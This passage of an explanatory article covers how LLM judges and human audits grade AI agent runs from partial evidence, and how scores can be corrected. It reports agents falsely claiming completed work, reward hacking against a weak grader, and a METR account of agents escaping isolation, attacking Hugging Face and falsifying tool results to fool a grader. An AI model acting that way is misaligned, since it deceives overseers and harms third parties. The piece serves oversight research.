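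The judge was Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, and it saw the agent's actions, the tool results and the final answer. On customer service tasks, the tuned rubric had five criteria. One required the agent to complete the request with the customer's explicit confirmation, and another counted tool errors against the agent. These were the results on 62 new runs:

| Rubric | False passes (of 52 failed runs) | False fails (of 10 successful runs) | Pass rate (true rate 16%) |
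|---|---|---|---|
| General | 9 | 8 | 18% |
| General, with four graded examples | 17 | 7 | 32% |
| Tuned | 6 | 8 | 13% |

Undeserved credit fell from 9 runs with the general rubric to 6 with the tuned one, a drop of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as about half. A difference of three runs could easily be chance (p = 0.25). In one of the three, the booking tool had returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that it had made the booking. The judge with the general rubric accepted the claim, and the judge with the tuned rubric rejected it. Both could see the error message, so the tuning improved how the judge used the evidence it had but didn't address missing evidence.

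False fails didn't rise, but they had little room to, because the judge rejected eight of the ten successful runs with either rubric. Its discrimination was about 3 points with the general rubric and 9 with the tuned one. Quinn and colleagues argue that false passes matter more because they let a broken agent into use, while a false fail only leads to a retry. That is reasonable when false fails are rare, but here a developer who repeated every rejected task would repeat four-fifths of the successful ones.

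The tuning target may also have favoured strictness. The search was for the rubric that agreed most often with the results of 26 runs, only 4 of which were successes. A rubric that failed every run would have agreed with 22 of the 26 results, while the winning rubric agreed with 20. A rubric could therefore have raised its agreement by passing fewer runs, without getting any better at recognising failures. A designer could avoid this by tuning on equal numbers of successes and failures, or by stating in advance how many false fails they would accept to avoid one false pass.

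On a second set of tasks, in which agents shopped online, the tuned rubric reduced false passes only from 23 to 22 of 47 failures. Its average error against the true scores rose from 0.288 to 0.336 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Tuning prompts without real outcomes can greatly increase a grader's error. Dev and colleagues tuned their prompts automatically on examples invented by a model, which raised GPT-4.1's error on the replies to harmful requests from 0.098 to 0.469. They suspect the prompts had adapted to quirks of the invented examples.

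### Choosing the screenshots that matter

When a record is too long to show in full, a designer can try to keep the parts that decide the verdict. The judge that did best in the tests by Xue and colleagues, called WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model reads the task and lists its key points, which are the requirements that the task states explicitly.
2. The model describes every screenshot and rates from 1 to 5 how much it bears on those points. Screenshots rated 3 or higher go forward.
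3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the list of the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's closing reply, because Xue and colleagues had found false statements in such replies.

WebJudge agreed with people more often overall than the judges that were given every screenshot or only the last one, and its agreement stayed fairly high even on runs of 80 steps. Selecting screenshots may not be the only reason, since WebJudge also lists the key points and ignores the closing reply. In the study of phone agents, choosing eight informative screenshots worked no better than taking eight at even intervals.

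The same procedure can inflate or deflate the score, depending on the model that carries it out. With GPT-4o, WebJudge overstated the success rate of all six agents, by 7.8 points on average. With o4-mini it understated all six, by an average of 3.8 points. On the web-agent runs that Lù and colleagues had collected, the contrast was larger:

| Model running WebJudge | Precision | Recall | Runs passed per 100 real successes |
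|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 71% | 97 |
| o4-mini | 82% | 48% | 58 |

The o4-mini version rejected more than half of the successful runs. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the judge to fail any action that had no visible result. Withholding credit this way will reject good work whenever an application makes a change without displaying it, as happened with the songs added to a playing queue.

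Selection also takes a lot of computation, because the model has to look at each screenshot separately and some runs have more than a hundred. To reduce this, Xue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to do the selecting. The larger model is then called only twice per run, and agreement with people was 87%, about the same as before.

### A tenth of the source

A judge checking an answer against a written source can find nearly as many errors with a small selection of the source as with all of it. For each claim in an answer, Kumar and colleagues showed the judge the three closest sentences of the source, which came to 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the errors, against 92.7% with the whole source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, and so missed the target the researchers had set beforehand. When they instead removed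 only those closest sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. A judge can therefore do worse with most of a source than with a tenth of it, if the missing part is what supports the claims.

In a different change, the researchers numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for every complaint. False alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge found only half a percentage point fewer errors. This rule requires evidence for criticism, whereas the checklist's rule mainly guards against undeserved credit. A judge that tends to be harsh may need this kind of rule more.

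Selecting evidence by how closely it matches the claims works badly when the fault is an omission. The kettle agent's reply mentions a $48 refund and the customer's card, so the closest parts of the record are the order and the payment. Nothing in the reply resembles the policy line that requires an eligibility check, so the selection would probably leave that line out, and the judge would find every claim well supported.

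WebJudge's approach is safer because it starts from the task's requirements. But its instructions forbid the model to add any requirement not stated in the task, and the customer's message doesn't mention eligibility. For a task like this one, the designer would have to include the shop's written procedure in the text the model draws the key points from.

### Judges that go and look

A judge with access to the environment doesn't have to rely on evidence that someone else selected. In the sales-pivot-analysis case, it could have opened the saved file. *AJ-Bench* measures how much such access helps, using 516 runs from 155 tasks in web research, files and databases, and office documents. For the web research tasks, the judge could search the web itself. For the others, the researchers replayed the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the final state, which the judge could then explore with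 tools.

These are the F1 scores:

| Judge | Reads the record only | Can also use tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1 | Not tested |

Both models improved by about 13 points. *AJ-Bench* states that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them. DeepSeek-V3.2 did, but GPT-5-mini with tools still scored below Gemini 3 Pro without them. A stronger model without tools can therefore be as good a judge as a weaker model that has them.

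The gain varied widely by task type. GPT-5-mini improved by 31 points on presentation slides and 24 on text documents, but by less than 2 on databases. The judge could inspect the databases fully, so access alone was evidently not enough. It also has to work out which query would expose a mistake. Allowing more rounds of tool use helped on the tasks where the researchers varied the limit, and most of the benefit came from the first few extra rounds. More reasoning before the verdict did not help consistently.

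F1 doesn't show directly whether tools mainly prevented false passes or false fails. For the slides, though, one can work out part of the answer. There were two runs for each task. If one was a success and the other a failure, then

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f),

where r is the share of successful runs that the judge passed and f is the share of failed runs that it passed. Without tools, GPT-5-mini's F1 on slides was 0.45. Even if it passed every failed run (f = 1), r can't have been above about 0.58, so it rejected at least 42% of the good work. With tools its F1 was 0.76, which means that it rejected at most 38%. On these tasks, letting the judge look for evidence must have made it less harsh towards successful runs. Whether it also made the judge stricter with failed ones isn't clear from the published figures.

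Each office task needed its own cloud computer for the replay. The researchers also left out office tasks whose final state was unstable and web questions whose answers change quickly, so the results come from environments that are unusually easy to inspect. Replay wouldn't work for the kettle shop, because repeating the agent's actions would pay the refund twice. The shop's judge would instead need read-only access to the live payment records. It would also have to allow for changes since the run, such as a later refund by another employee.

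### Actions that leave no trace

A judge that investigates can recover only the evidence the environment has kept. If the eligibility check writes nothing to the shop's database, the only evidence of it is in the transcript, and the judge should abstain if that part is missing.

The same is true of an agent that reads a private file it had no reason to open, or one that deletes a document and then restores it. In both cases the final state looks as it should, so checking the outcome more carefully won't reveal the action unless the system logged it.

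The remedy for such cases has to be in place before the agent starts work. The shop could have its tools write every call to a log that the agent can't edit. A missing entry for the eligibility check would then be strong evidence that the agent skipped it. Or the shop could change the payment tool to reject any refund without a reference number from a completed check. The careless run would then fail at the payment step, and a judge would see the rejection in the record.

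## How can scores be corrected when part of the evidence is missing?

An evaluator can correct a grader's average score by regrading a random sample of the runs with full evidence. The correction estimates how many runs succeeded, but not which ones. It doesn't work when the evidence the grader sees contains no sign of the failures, and it is often wrong when reused for a different agent or kind of task.

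### Regrading a random sample

An *audit sample* is a random subset of the runs that someone grades again with the whole transcript and access to the environment. Suppose a grader has seen only the closing messages of 1,000 runs. The evaluator picks 200 at random, and people check those against the transcripts and records:

| | Grader passed | Grader failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly succeeded | 95 | 5 | 100 |
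| Truly failed | 40 | 60 | 100 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of successful runs that the grader passes, here 0.95. *Specificity* is the share of failed runs that it rejects, here 0.60. Discrimination is sensitivity + specificity − 1, here 0.55, or 55 percentage points.

The audit has to include both runs scored as passes and runs scored as failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reviewed 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures, so it could find false fails but not false passes. Liu and colleagues audited only positive scores, so they could not find false fails. An evaluator may check a larger share of one group if she knows each run's chance of being selected. If she audits one pass in ten and one fail in two, each audited pass represents ten runs and each audited fail represents two.

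Auditors should not see the grader's verdict. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the labelling form displayed it, and the researchers concede that this may have biased the human labels towards the grader's. Auditors also need the evidence that the grader lacked. If they too read only the closing messages, the corrected scores will still rest on partial evidence.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

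Write θ for the true success rate. The grader passes successful runs at a rate equal to its sensitivity, and failed runs at a rate of 1 − specificity, so

observed rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. Suppose the grader passed 70% of the 800 runs that nobody audited. Then

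θ = (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.55 ≈ 55%.

We can check this on 1,000 hypothetical runs. If 545 succeed, the grader passes about 518 of them and about 182 of the 455 failures, for a total of 700 passes. About a quarter of the passes are false, and the formula can't be used to identify which ones.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to language-model judges and worked out when the raw score is too high. It is too high whenever the true rate is below

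(1 − specificity) / ((1 − specificity) + (1 − sensitivity)),

and too low above that point. For the grader in the example, the crossover is 0.40 / 0.45, or 89%. It inflates the score of most agents, but an agent that succeeded 95% of the time would score only 92%. So even a grader with fixed error rates can inflate one agent's score and deflate another's.

Lee and colleagues tested the correction in simulations with 1,000 runs, 200 audited cases, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. Their 95% intervals for the corrected rate contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates.

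### When there is nothing to correct with

The formula divides by the grader's discrimination, so it magnifies errors more when the grader is weak. An error of one point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by 1.8 points when discrimination is 0.55, and by 20 points when it is 0.05.

When the grader's discrimination is zero, the formula becomes 0/0. The grader passes the same share of runs whatever the true rate is, so its pass rate contains no information about the agent. Mohammadi's reply-only judge, for example, had zero paired discrimination on faults that left the reply unchanged. Arithmetic can't correct the score in such cases, so the evaluator has to change what the grader sees or rely on the audit alone.

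A very small audit can also produce corrected rates below zero, which are impossible. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. With the example's error rates, any observed rate under 40% would also give a negative result. Rounding a negative result up to zero hides evidence that either the audit was too small or its error rates don't apply to these runs.

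### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, *prediction-powered inference*, does not use the grader's error rates. It takes the grader's pass rate on the unaudited runs and subtracts the average amount by which the grader overscored the audited runs. In the example, the grader passed 135 of the 200 audited runs (67.5%), but only 100 had succeeded (50%), so it overscored them by 17.5 points. Subtracting this from the 70% pass rate on the unaudited runs gives an estimate of 52.5%.

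Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) lists a growing number of uses in AI evaluation. A refined version, PPI++, starts from the audit's own success rate and lets the grader's verdicts adjust it:

estimate = audit success rate + λ × (pass rate on other runs − pass rate on audited runs).

λ should be larger when the verdicts track the truth more closely. In the example, the best value is about 0.5, which gives 50% + 0.5 × 2.5 points, or about 51%. Fiedler (2026) points out in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that when the grader can't tell good work from bad, λ falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the audit alone. The estimate is then no more precise than the audit, but it remains stable.

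These are the results for the example, with approximate 95% margins:

| Method | Estimated success rate | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 70% | ±3 points, around the wrong number |
| Rogan-Gladen | 55% | ±11 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 52.5% | ±7 points |
| PPI++ | 51% | ±6 points |
| Audit alone, ignoring the grader | 50% | ±7 points |

The Rogan-Gladen estimate is less precise in this example than counting the successes in the audit. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge equally accurate on good and bad work must be right more than about 85% of the time for Rogan-Gladen to be more precise than counting the same human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge. They checked seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was on an easier benchmark.

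Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan-Gladen for any imperfect judge that does better than chance, provided the audit is a random sample of the same work. In their simulations with a judge that was right 60% of the time, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals. They also estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to three other models on Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the votes as the audit. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan-Gladen and 0.27 to 0.30 wide with PPI++.

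Even the better result is less impressive than it looks, because the judges' verdicts seem to have added nothing to the audits. Each audit had only 40 to 50 votes, and an ordinary interval from those votes alone would be about 0.25 wide. Corrected scores are worth having when the grader is good, but with a poor grader the money is better spent on a larger audit.

All these margins assume that the evaluator fixes the size of the audit beforehand. If the evaluator instead keeps checking runs until the interval looks decisive, ordinary intervals are far too narrow. In simulations from *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026), nominal 95% intervals recomputed after every run contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of cases. The paper offers a wider interval that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it.

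### Runs that nobody can check

Sometimes auditors cannot check part of the work, for instance because a website has changed since the run or nobody logged the action. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 runs are checkable and 420 of those succeeded. The true success rate for all 1,000 runs is then between 42% (420/1,000), if the other 400 all failed, and 82% (820/1,000), if they all succeeded.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) credits this approach to the economist Charles Manski, who proposed it in 1989. The width of the range always equals the missing share, here 40 points. According to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026), narrowing the range requires further information or assumptions.

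An evaluator who drops the 400 runs and reports 70% assumes that the unchecked runs succeeded as often as the checked ones. That is plausible if a server lost the records at random, but much less so if the long, messy runs are the ones missing records. A weaker assumption, that the unchecked tasks were at least as hard as the checked ones, may be easier to defend. At most 70% of the unchecked runs would then have succeeded, which narrows the range for the overall success rate to 42–70%.

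### Corrections from easy tasks

The grader has usually given a verdict on the 400 unchecked runs too. Its error rates on the 600 checked runs can be used to correct the score for those 400 only if the error rates are the same in both groups, and there are good reasons to think they aren't.

Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of web-agent runs collected by Lù and colleagues, in which three judges had sensitivities of 84% to 88% on the shortest third of the runs and 18% to 48% on the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun this analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself caused the drop. Suppose the example grader's sensitivity falls from 0.95 to 0.50 on long runs, while its specificity stays at 0.60. If half the long runs succeed, the grader passes 45% of them. A correction that still uses the old sensitivity of 0.95 turns that into (0.45 − 0.40) / 0.55, or 9%. The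 correction therefore increases the underestimate from 5 points to 41.

A judge's error rates can differ between agents even on the same tasks. In *AgentLTL*, the judge of code-search answers passed the weakest agent's answers most often. If the judge had the same error rates for every agent and passed correct answers more often than wrong ones, it would have passed the weakest agent's answers least often.

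Fiedler found a striking case with biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. Here is its estimated lead, in points:

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, the same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| PPI++, a separate audit for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

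The judges' discrimination was 38 and 53 points on Qwen's answers but only 9 and 18 on Gemma's. Correcting both models' scores with the same pair of error rates made a wrong comparison worse. Auditing each model separately put the right model ahead but overstated its lead.

Lee and colleagues have a fair argument for Rogan-Gladen. If the error rates hold but the new agent succeeds more often, prediction-powered inference fails. When an agent succeeds 80% of the time, the example grader passes 84% of its runs. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the old 17.5 points and gives 66.5%, while Rogan-Gladen gives the correct 80%. But that advantage depends on the error rates staying the same, and the cases above suggest that they often don't.

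One could measure the error rates separately for each kind of run and reweight them to match the new tasks. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) notes that this works only if similar cases have the same chance of being correct in the audited and new sets, and the audited set covers every kind of case in the new one. Meeting the second requirement takes many audited runs. Ameur and colleagues simulated runs of 48 kinds, defined by length, type of task and number of tool calls. The share of target runs belonging to a kind with enough labels was only 21% with 600 audited runs, and 80% with 4,800.

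A fresh random audit of the target runs avoids the problem. In another simulation, with four agents, Ameur and colleagues reused a single pair of error rates, got errors of up to 24.5 points, and never recovered the right ranking in 250 attempts. Random audits of the agents' own runs kept the average error below 0.3 points. These results are largely simulated, but the reason for them is general. A random audit of the target runs doesn't require the grader's errors to follow any pattern.

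When no such audit is possible, reporting a range is safer than extrapolating. In one example, extrapolating from short runs gave 43.1%, but the true figure was 52.5%. Treating the results of the unsupported fifth of the runs as unknown gave a range of 44.5% to 64.5%, which includes the true figure.

### After training against the grader

An old audit of a grader is especially likely to become outdated when an agent is trained on that grader's scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response, such as a keyword. An agent can learn to trigger systematic errors but not random ones.

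A specificity of 0.60 is an average over different kinds of failure. Suppose 60% of failures show in the closing message, and the example grader rejects 97% of those. The other 40% look exactly like successes, so it rejects 5% of them, the same share as for real successes. Its overall specificity is then about 0.60. If training removes the visible failures and leaves the hidden ones, the grader passes 95% of all runs, and the old correction gives a success rate of (0.95 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 100%, even if half the runs still fail.

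Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this kind of drift. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini deciding which rubric criteria each answer met. At regular intervals, three stronger judges reviewed the criteria that had newly earned credit. The share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger training grader, the share stayed below 30% and didn't rise. GPT-4o-mini was a weak grader, but its view wasn't restricted, so the experiment shows that error rates can shift during training but not how much a partial view adds to them.

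No monitor can detect the shift from the training record alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, consider a grader that accepts all correct work and some incorrect work. They prove that the record of prompts, responses and scores looks the same whether or not the accepted work contains errors, because it depends only on the grader's verdicts. An audit with true labels supplies the missing information.

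In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) fit a correction to the grader's scores on one system, then audit a few outputs from each new system to test whether the average error is still zero. The correction held for three other systems but overstated the average score of a deliberately unhelpful one by 0.31. GPT-5 supplied the "true" labels, so the test measures agreement with a stronger model rather than with people. When the test fails, their rule is to fit a new correction or report no score. A small audit can miss a moderate error, so passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it.

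### What an evaluation report should state

Fiedler recommends that reports give the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, say whether several models share one correction, and make weaker claims when the judge discriminates poorly. For a grader with a partial view, a reader also needs to know what was missing. A report should therefore state:

- what the grader saw, including any length limit, whether the designer marked the cuts, and which model, prompt and software version produced the verdicts;
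- what share of runs had evidence missing and why, and how the score treats abstentions;
- how the evaluator chose the audited runs, how many true successes and failures they contained, and what evidence the auditors had;
- whether the audited runs came from the same agent and the same kinds of task as the score, and from before or after any training against the grader;
- the raw pass rate next to the corrected one, with the method and the margin;
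- the share of runs that nobody could check, and the lowest and highest success rates that it allows.

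## What does this mean for overseeing long tasks?

Graders of long tasks usually have to work from partial evidence, because the full record is more than they can read. The *June 2026 Progress Report* from METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, describes agents completing tasks that would take people weeks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) examined 12 real agent sessions in *Parsing the Stream*. The median record was about 6 million tokens long, more than any of the models they used could take in at once.

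People can't read all of the work either. *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that a person needs about two hours to annotate one run on a common software benchmark. At that rate, 1,000 runs would take one person about a year of full-time work. So a grader reads a sample, searches for particular things, works from a summary or trusts the agent's own report.

A model may not read all of a record even when the record fits in its context window. Smyth and colleagues asked agents built on 12 models to review sets of files small enough to fit. In 67.9% of runs, the agent missed at least one file. In 53% of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The files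 were code and documents, not transcripts, but a grader that opens a long transcript piece by piece could skip parts in the same way. The grader's tool log is better evidence of what it read than its report.

### What a random sample can show

Suppose a run has 200 steps, one of them is faulty, and the grader reads 20 at random. The chance that it reads the faulty step is 20/200, or 10%. To raise the chance to 90%, it has to read 180 steps, so sampling saves little work if the aim is to catch the fault.

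Finding no fault in a sample is also weak evidence that the whole run has none. Suppose 400 of 1,000 runs contain one such fault. The grader finds the fault in 40 of them and sees nothing wrong in the other 960 runs, of which 360 (37.5%) are faulty. If it passes those 960, it reports a 96% success rate when the true rate is 60%.

Overseers can still estimate the total number of faults from a partial check, as auditors do from a sample. If a tenth of the steps contain 40 faults, the estimate for the whole task is about 400.

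Some faults are harder to catch because the grader must see two steps to recognise them. If a faulty step looks wrong only beside one particular earlier step, a random sample of 20 steps will include both about 1% of the time. Such faults are common. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had people mark the mistake responsible for each failure in 400 customer service runs. In 46% of cases, the mistake contradicted something earlier in the run, such as a tool result, rather than the task instructions. The skipped eligibility check in the kettle case is even harder to catch, because the grader must look at everything before the payment to know that no check took place.

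Real runs often contain several errors, which makes it easier to find one but harder to know whether it mattered. If 8 of 200 steps are faulty, a random sample of 20 steps has a 58% chance of including at least one of them. Qi and colleagues counted an average of 7.6 errors per run in 50 failed runs. Only one error in each run was responsible for the failure, and the agents later repaired 62% of the others.

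### Finding the mistake in a complete record

Models are poor at locating mistakes even when they receive the whole record. *TRAIL* (2025), an early test, contains 148 agent records with 841 labelled errors, according to *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026). Pakhomov and Nijkamp report that the best model scored roughly 11% on *TRAIL*.

Newer tests ask for a single step. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, asked six models for the first mistake in a run. Qi and colleagues asked seven models for the earliest mistake that caused the failure. These are the best results from models that simply read the record:

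| Study | Type of task | Average steps | Best model finds the exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Data analysis in biology | 10 | 63% |
| | Software | 28 | 27% |
| | Computer use | 33 | 32% |
| Qi and colleagues | Customer service | 29 | 53% |
| | Harder software tasks | 120 | 17% |

Long runs seem harder to grade, but the tasks differ in other ways too. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by looking at the longest quarter of runs within each dataset, where accuracy at finding the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. Some drop is inevitable, since a longer run has more steps that a grader could wrongly pick. Near misses are also common. On software tasks, GPT-5.5 named the exact step in 22% of faulty runs and came within three steps in 49%.

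A grader doesn't always need the exact step. Rahman and colleagues also recorded whether each model thought the run contained a mistake at all. On software tasks, 306 runs were faulty and 294 were correct, so one can work out both kinds of error from the published precision and recall:

| Judge, with the full record | Faulty runs passed | Correct runs rejected | Pass rate (true rate 49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
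| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 55% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29% | 48% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 38% | 34% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68% | 17% | 76% |

An inflated score on a long task does not prove that the judge lacked evidence. Given the same complete records, one judge inflated the pass rate by about 26 points and another deflated it by 18. Discrimination was between 15 and 28 points for all four judges.

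Rahman and colleagues are too generous in concluding that models detect failure much more reliably in computer use. The best F1 score there was 88%, but a judge that flagged every run would have scored 86%, because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. GPT-5.5 caught 98% of the faulty runs but also rejected 80% of the correct ones.

Designers who keep only the end of a record can miss the mistake that made a run fail. In 84% of the study's failed software and computer-use runs, people had labelled the last step as correct. The mistake came earlier and was not visible in the last step.

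Training graders on labelled mistakes may help. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, to judge runs step by step, then used it to choose among several attempts at each task. On 89 computer-use tasks, the attempts Scout chose succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 84% for those Gemini 3.1 Pro chose, a difference of about five tasks. On 500 software tasks, Scout beat the best of the larger models by less than a point.

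### Searching instead of sampling

A targeted search can catch far more faults than a random sample for the same amount of reading. The chance of catching a fault is the chance of selecting the faulty step multiplied by the chance that the grader then recognises the fault. A grader that reads 20 of 200 steps at random has a 10% chance of reading the faulty one, and a good search could raise that chance close to 100%.

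For the kettle shop, a program could list every refund in the log and look for an eligibility check before each one. It could search all 200 steps with very little compute. If the log is complete and the program finds no check before a refund, then no check was done. A sample couldn't establish this, because the check might be in a step that wasn't sampled.

But someone has to know what to search for. Rahman and colleagues looked for unsafe actions, such as deleting data the task didn't require the agent to touch, and confirmed 65. A keyword scan missed 77% of them. Catching 23% is still better than the 10% expected from reading a random tenth of the steps, but a scan that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the agent did nothing unsafe.

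Models seem better at judging a step when someone points them to it than at finding that step themselves. Pisupati and colleagues had AI judges examine runs one step at a time, and human experts then reviewed the errors the judges flagged. The experts agreed with the best judge on an error's location about 88% of the time, and on both its location and explanation about 65% of the time. These figures don't measure how many errors the judges missed, because the experts reviewed only runs in which a judge had flagged something.

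Another approach is to compress the parts of the record that matter less. The system built by Qi and colleagues keeps the current step in full, summarises the two before it, and reduces the rest to a bare outline. Before it reports a mistake, it must quote both the mistaken statement or action and whatever that contradicts. On the 86 software runs of 120 steps, it found the responsible mistake in 24% of cases, against 17% for the best model reading the record directly, a difference of six runs. On the shorter customer service runs, it found the mistake in one more case in 400. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which structured tracing improved results by 1.2 points on short runs and 5.1 on long ones. Structure alone doesn't guarantee an improvement, though. Another system that Qi and colleagues tested found the mistake in only 2% of the longest runs.

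Pakhomov and Nijkamp got a much larger gain from a curated view. Their program reads the entire record and keeps a running account of the goal, the files touched, the tools used, and the calls still pending. Two models then answered 70 questions about the 12 sessions. With the curated view, they scored 0.87 and 0.85 out of 1. With the last 100,000 characters of the raw record, both scored about 0.48 and used 14 to 15 times as many tokens.

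This doesn't show that a summary beats a full record, because no model could read the full record. The answers to the questions were also things that the view lists by name, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp acknowledge. The raw ending was nearly useless for listing the files the agent had touched, but good enough for identifying the user's latest request. None of the questions were about whether the agent had done its work well. The study shows how to use few resources to preserve facts that a designer knows will matter.

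It also found that a summary should state what it covers. In a related test, an agent had to add up numbers from 120 files using a running total. The total was correct in all 30 runs, but in five of them the agent added a number that the total already included. When the researchers labelled the total with the files it covered and repeated those five runs, all five succeeded.

Checking a summary-based judge against a stronger model can hide the problem if both use the same summary. *Our Own Jev* trained a small judge on labels from a leading model, and both models received the same short description of each session. Neither had enough information to determine whether the tests had passed, so their agreement is no evidence that the description was sufficient.

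### AI analysts and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of what happens when people must rely on AI to read the record of what agents did.

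Three investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises to examine about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If the transcripts averaged 2 million tokens, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 130,000 hours to read them all. The investigators instead used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often managed teams of other agents. The agents searched every transcript for specified kinds of behaviour, rated what they found and wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. People checked selected passages.

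The analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft graph, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR also found that the model often "uncritically adopt[ed] the perspective of the agent" whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first may have been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the action.

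This resembles the effect of confident closing messages on judges, but here the analyst could also read the agent's private reasoning. METR worried that the summaries were too charitable about the agents' deception. It didn't measure how often this happened, so the case gives reason to suspect leniency but doesn't show how much there is.

Missing transcripts caused a separate problem. On the first two visits, the investigators had only transcripts found by searching for signs of the intrusion, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. They first learned that agents had falsified some of their own tool results on the third visit, when OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. A search aimed at tampering then found at least 96 successful cases that an earlier search for deception had missed. The falsifications that METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but they weaken the usual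 assumption that tool results are more trustworthy than an agent's claims. The agents were trying to fool a grader that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts.

Ryan Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, wrote that a single analyst could read only a tiny fraction of the data and that the explanations were often overconfident. Greenblatt thinks the difficulty of overseeing agents is growing faster than the help that better models provide. METR is more favourable in one respect, saying that an investigation like this would have been impossible in the time available without AI analysts.

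### Can debate supply the missing evidence?

Researchers have also studied judges who can't read the source but hear arguments from AI systems that can. In a *debate*, two systems argue for opposing answers. In *consultancy*, a single system argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used questions about stories that only the debaters could read. Model judges answered 48% of the questions correctly without help and 76% with a debate. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, found that debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was equally likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate clearly helped when the judge lacked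 the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less capable.

That pattern suggests that debate helps partly by giving the judge evidence. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, debaters could quote the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations. The judge therefore saw selected passages from the story along with the arguments, and each debater had a reason to find passages the other left out.

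In the kettle refund example, one debater could quote the policy line that requires an eligibility check and challenge the other to quote the check itself. If both have the full transcript and the other debater can't quote it, that would suggest the check was never done. But if the payment failed after the transcript ended, or the transcript has a gap where the check should be, neither debater could quote the missing evidence, and the judge would have only their arguments to go on.

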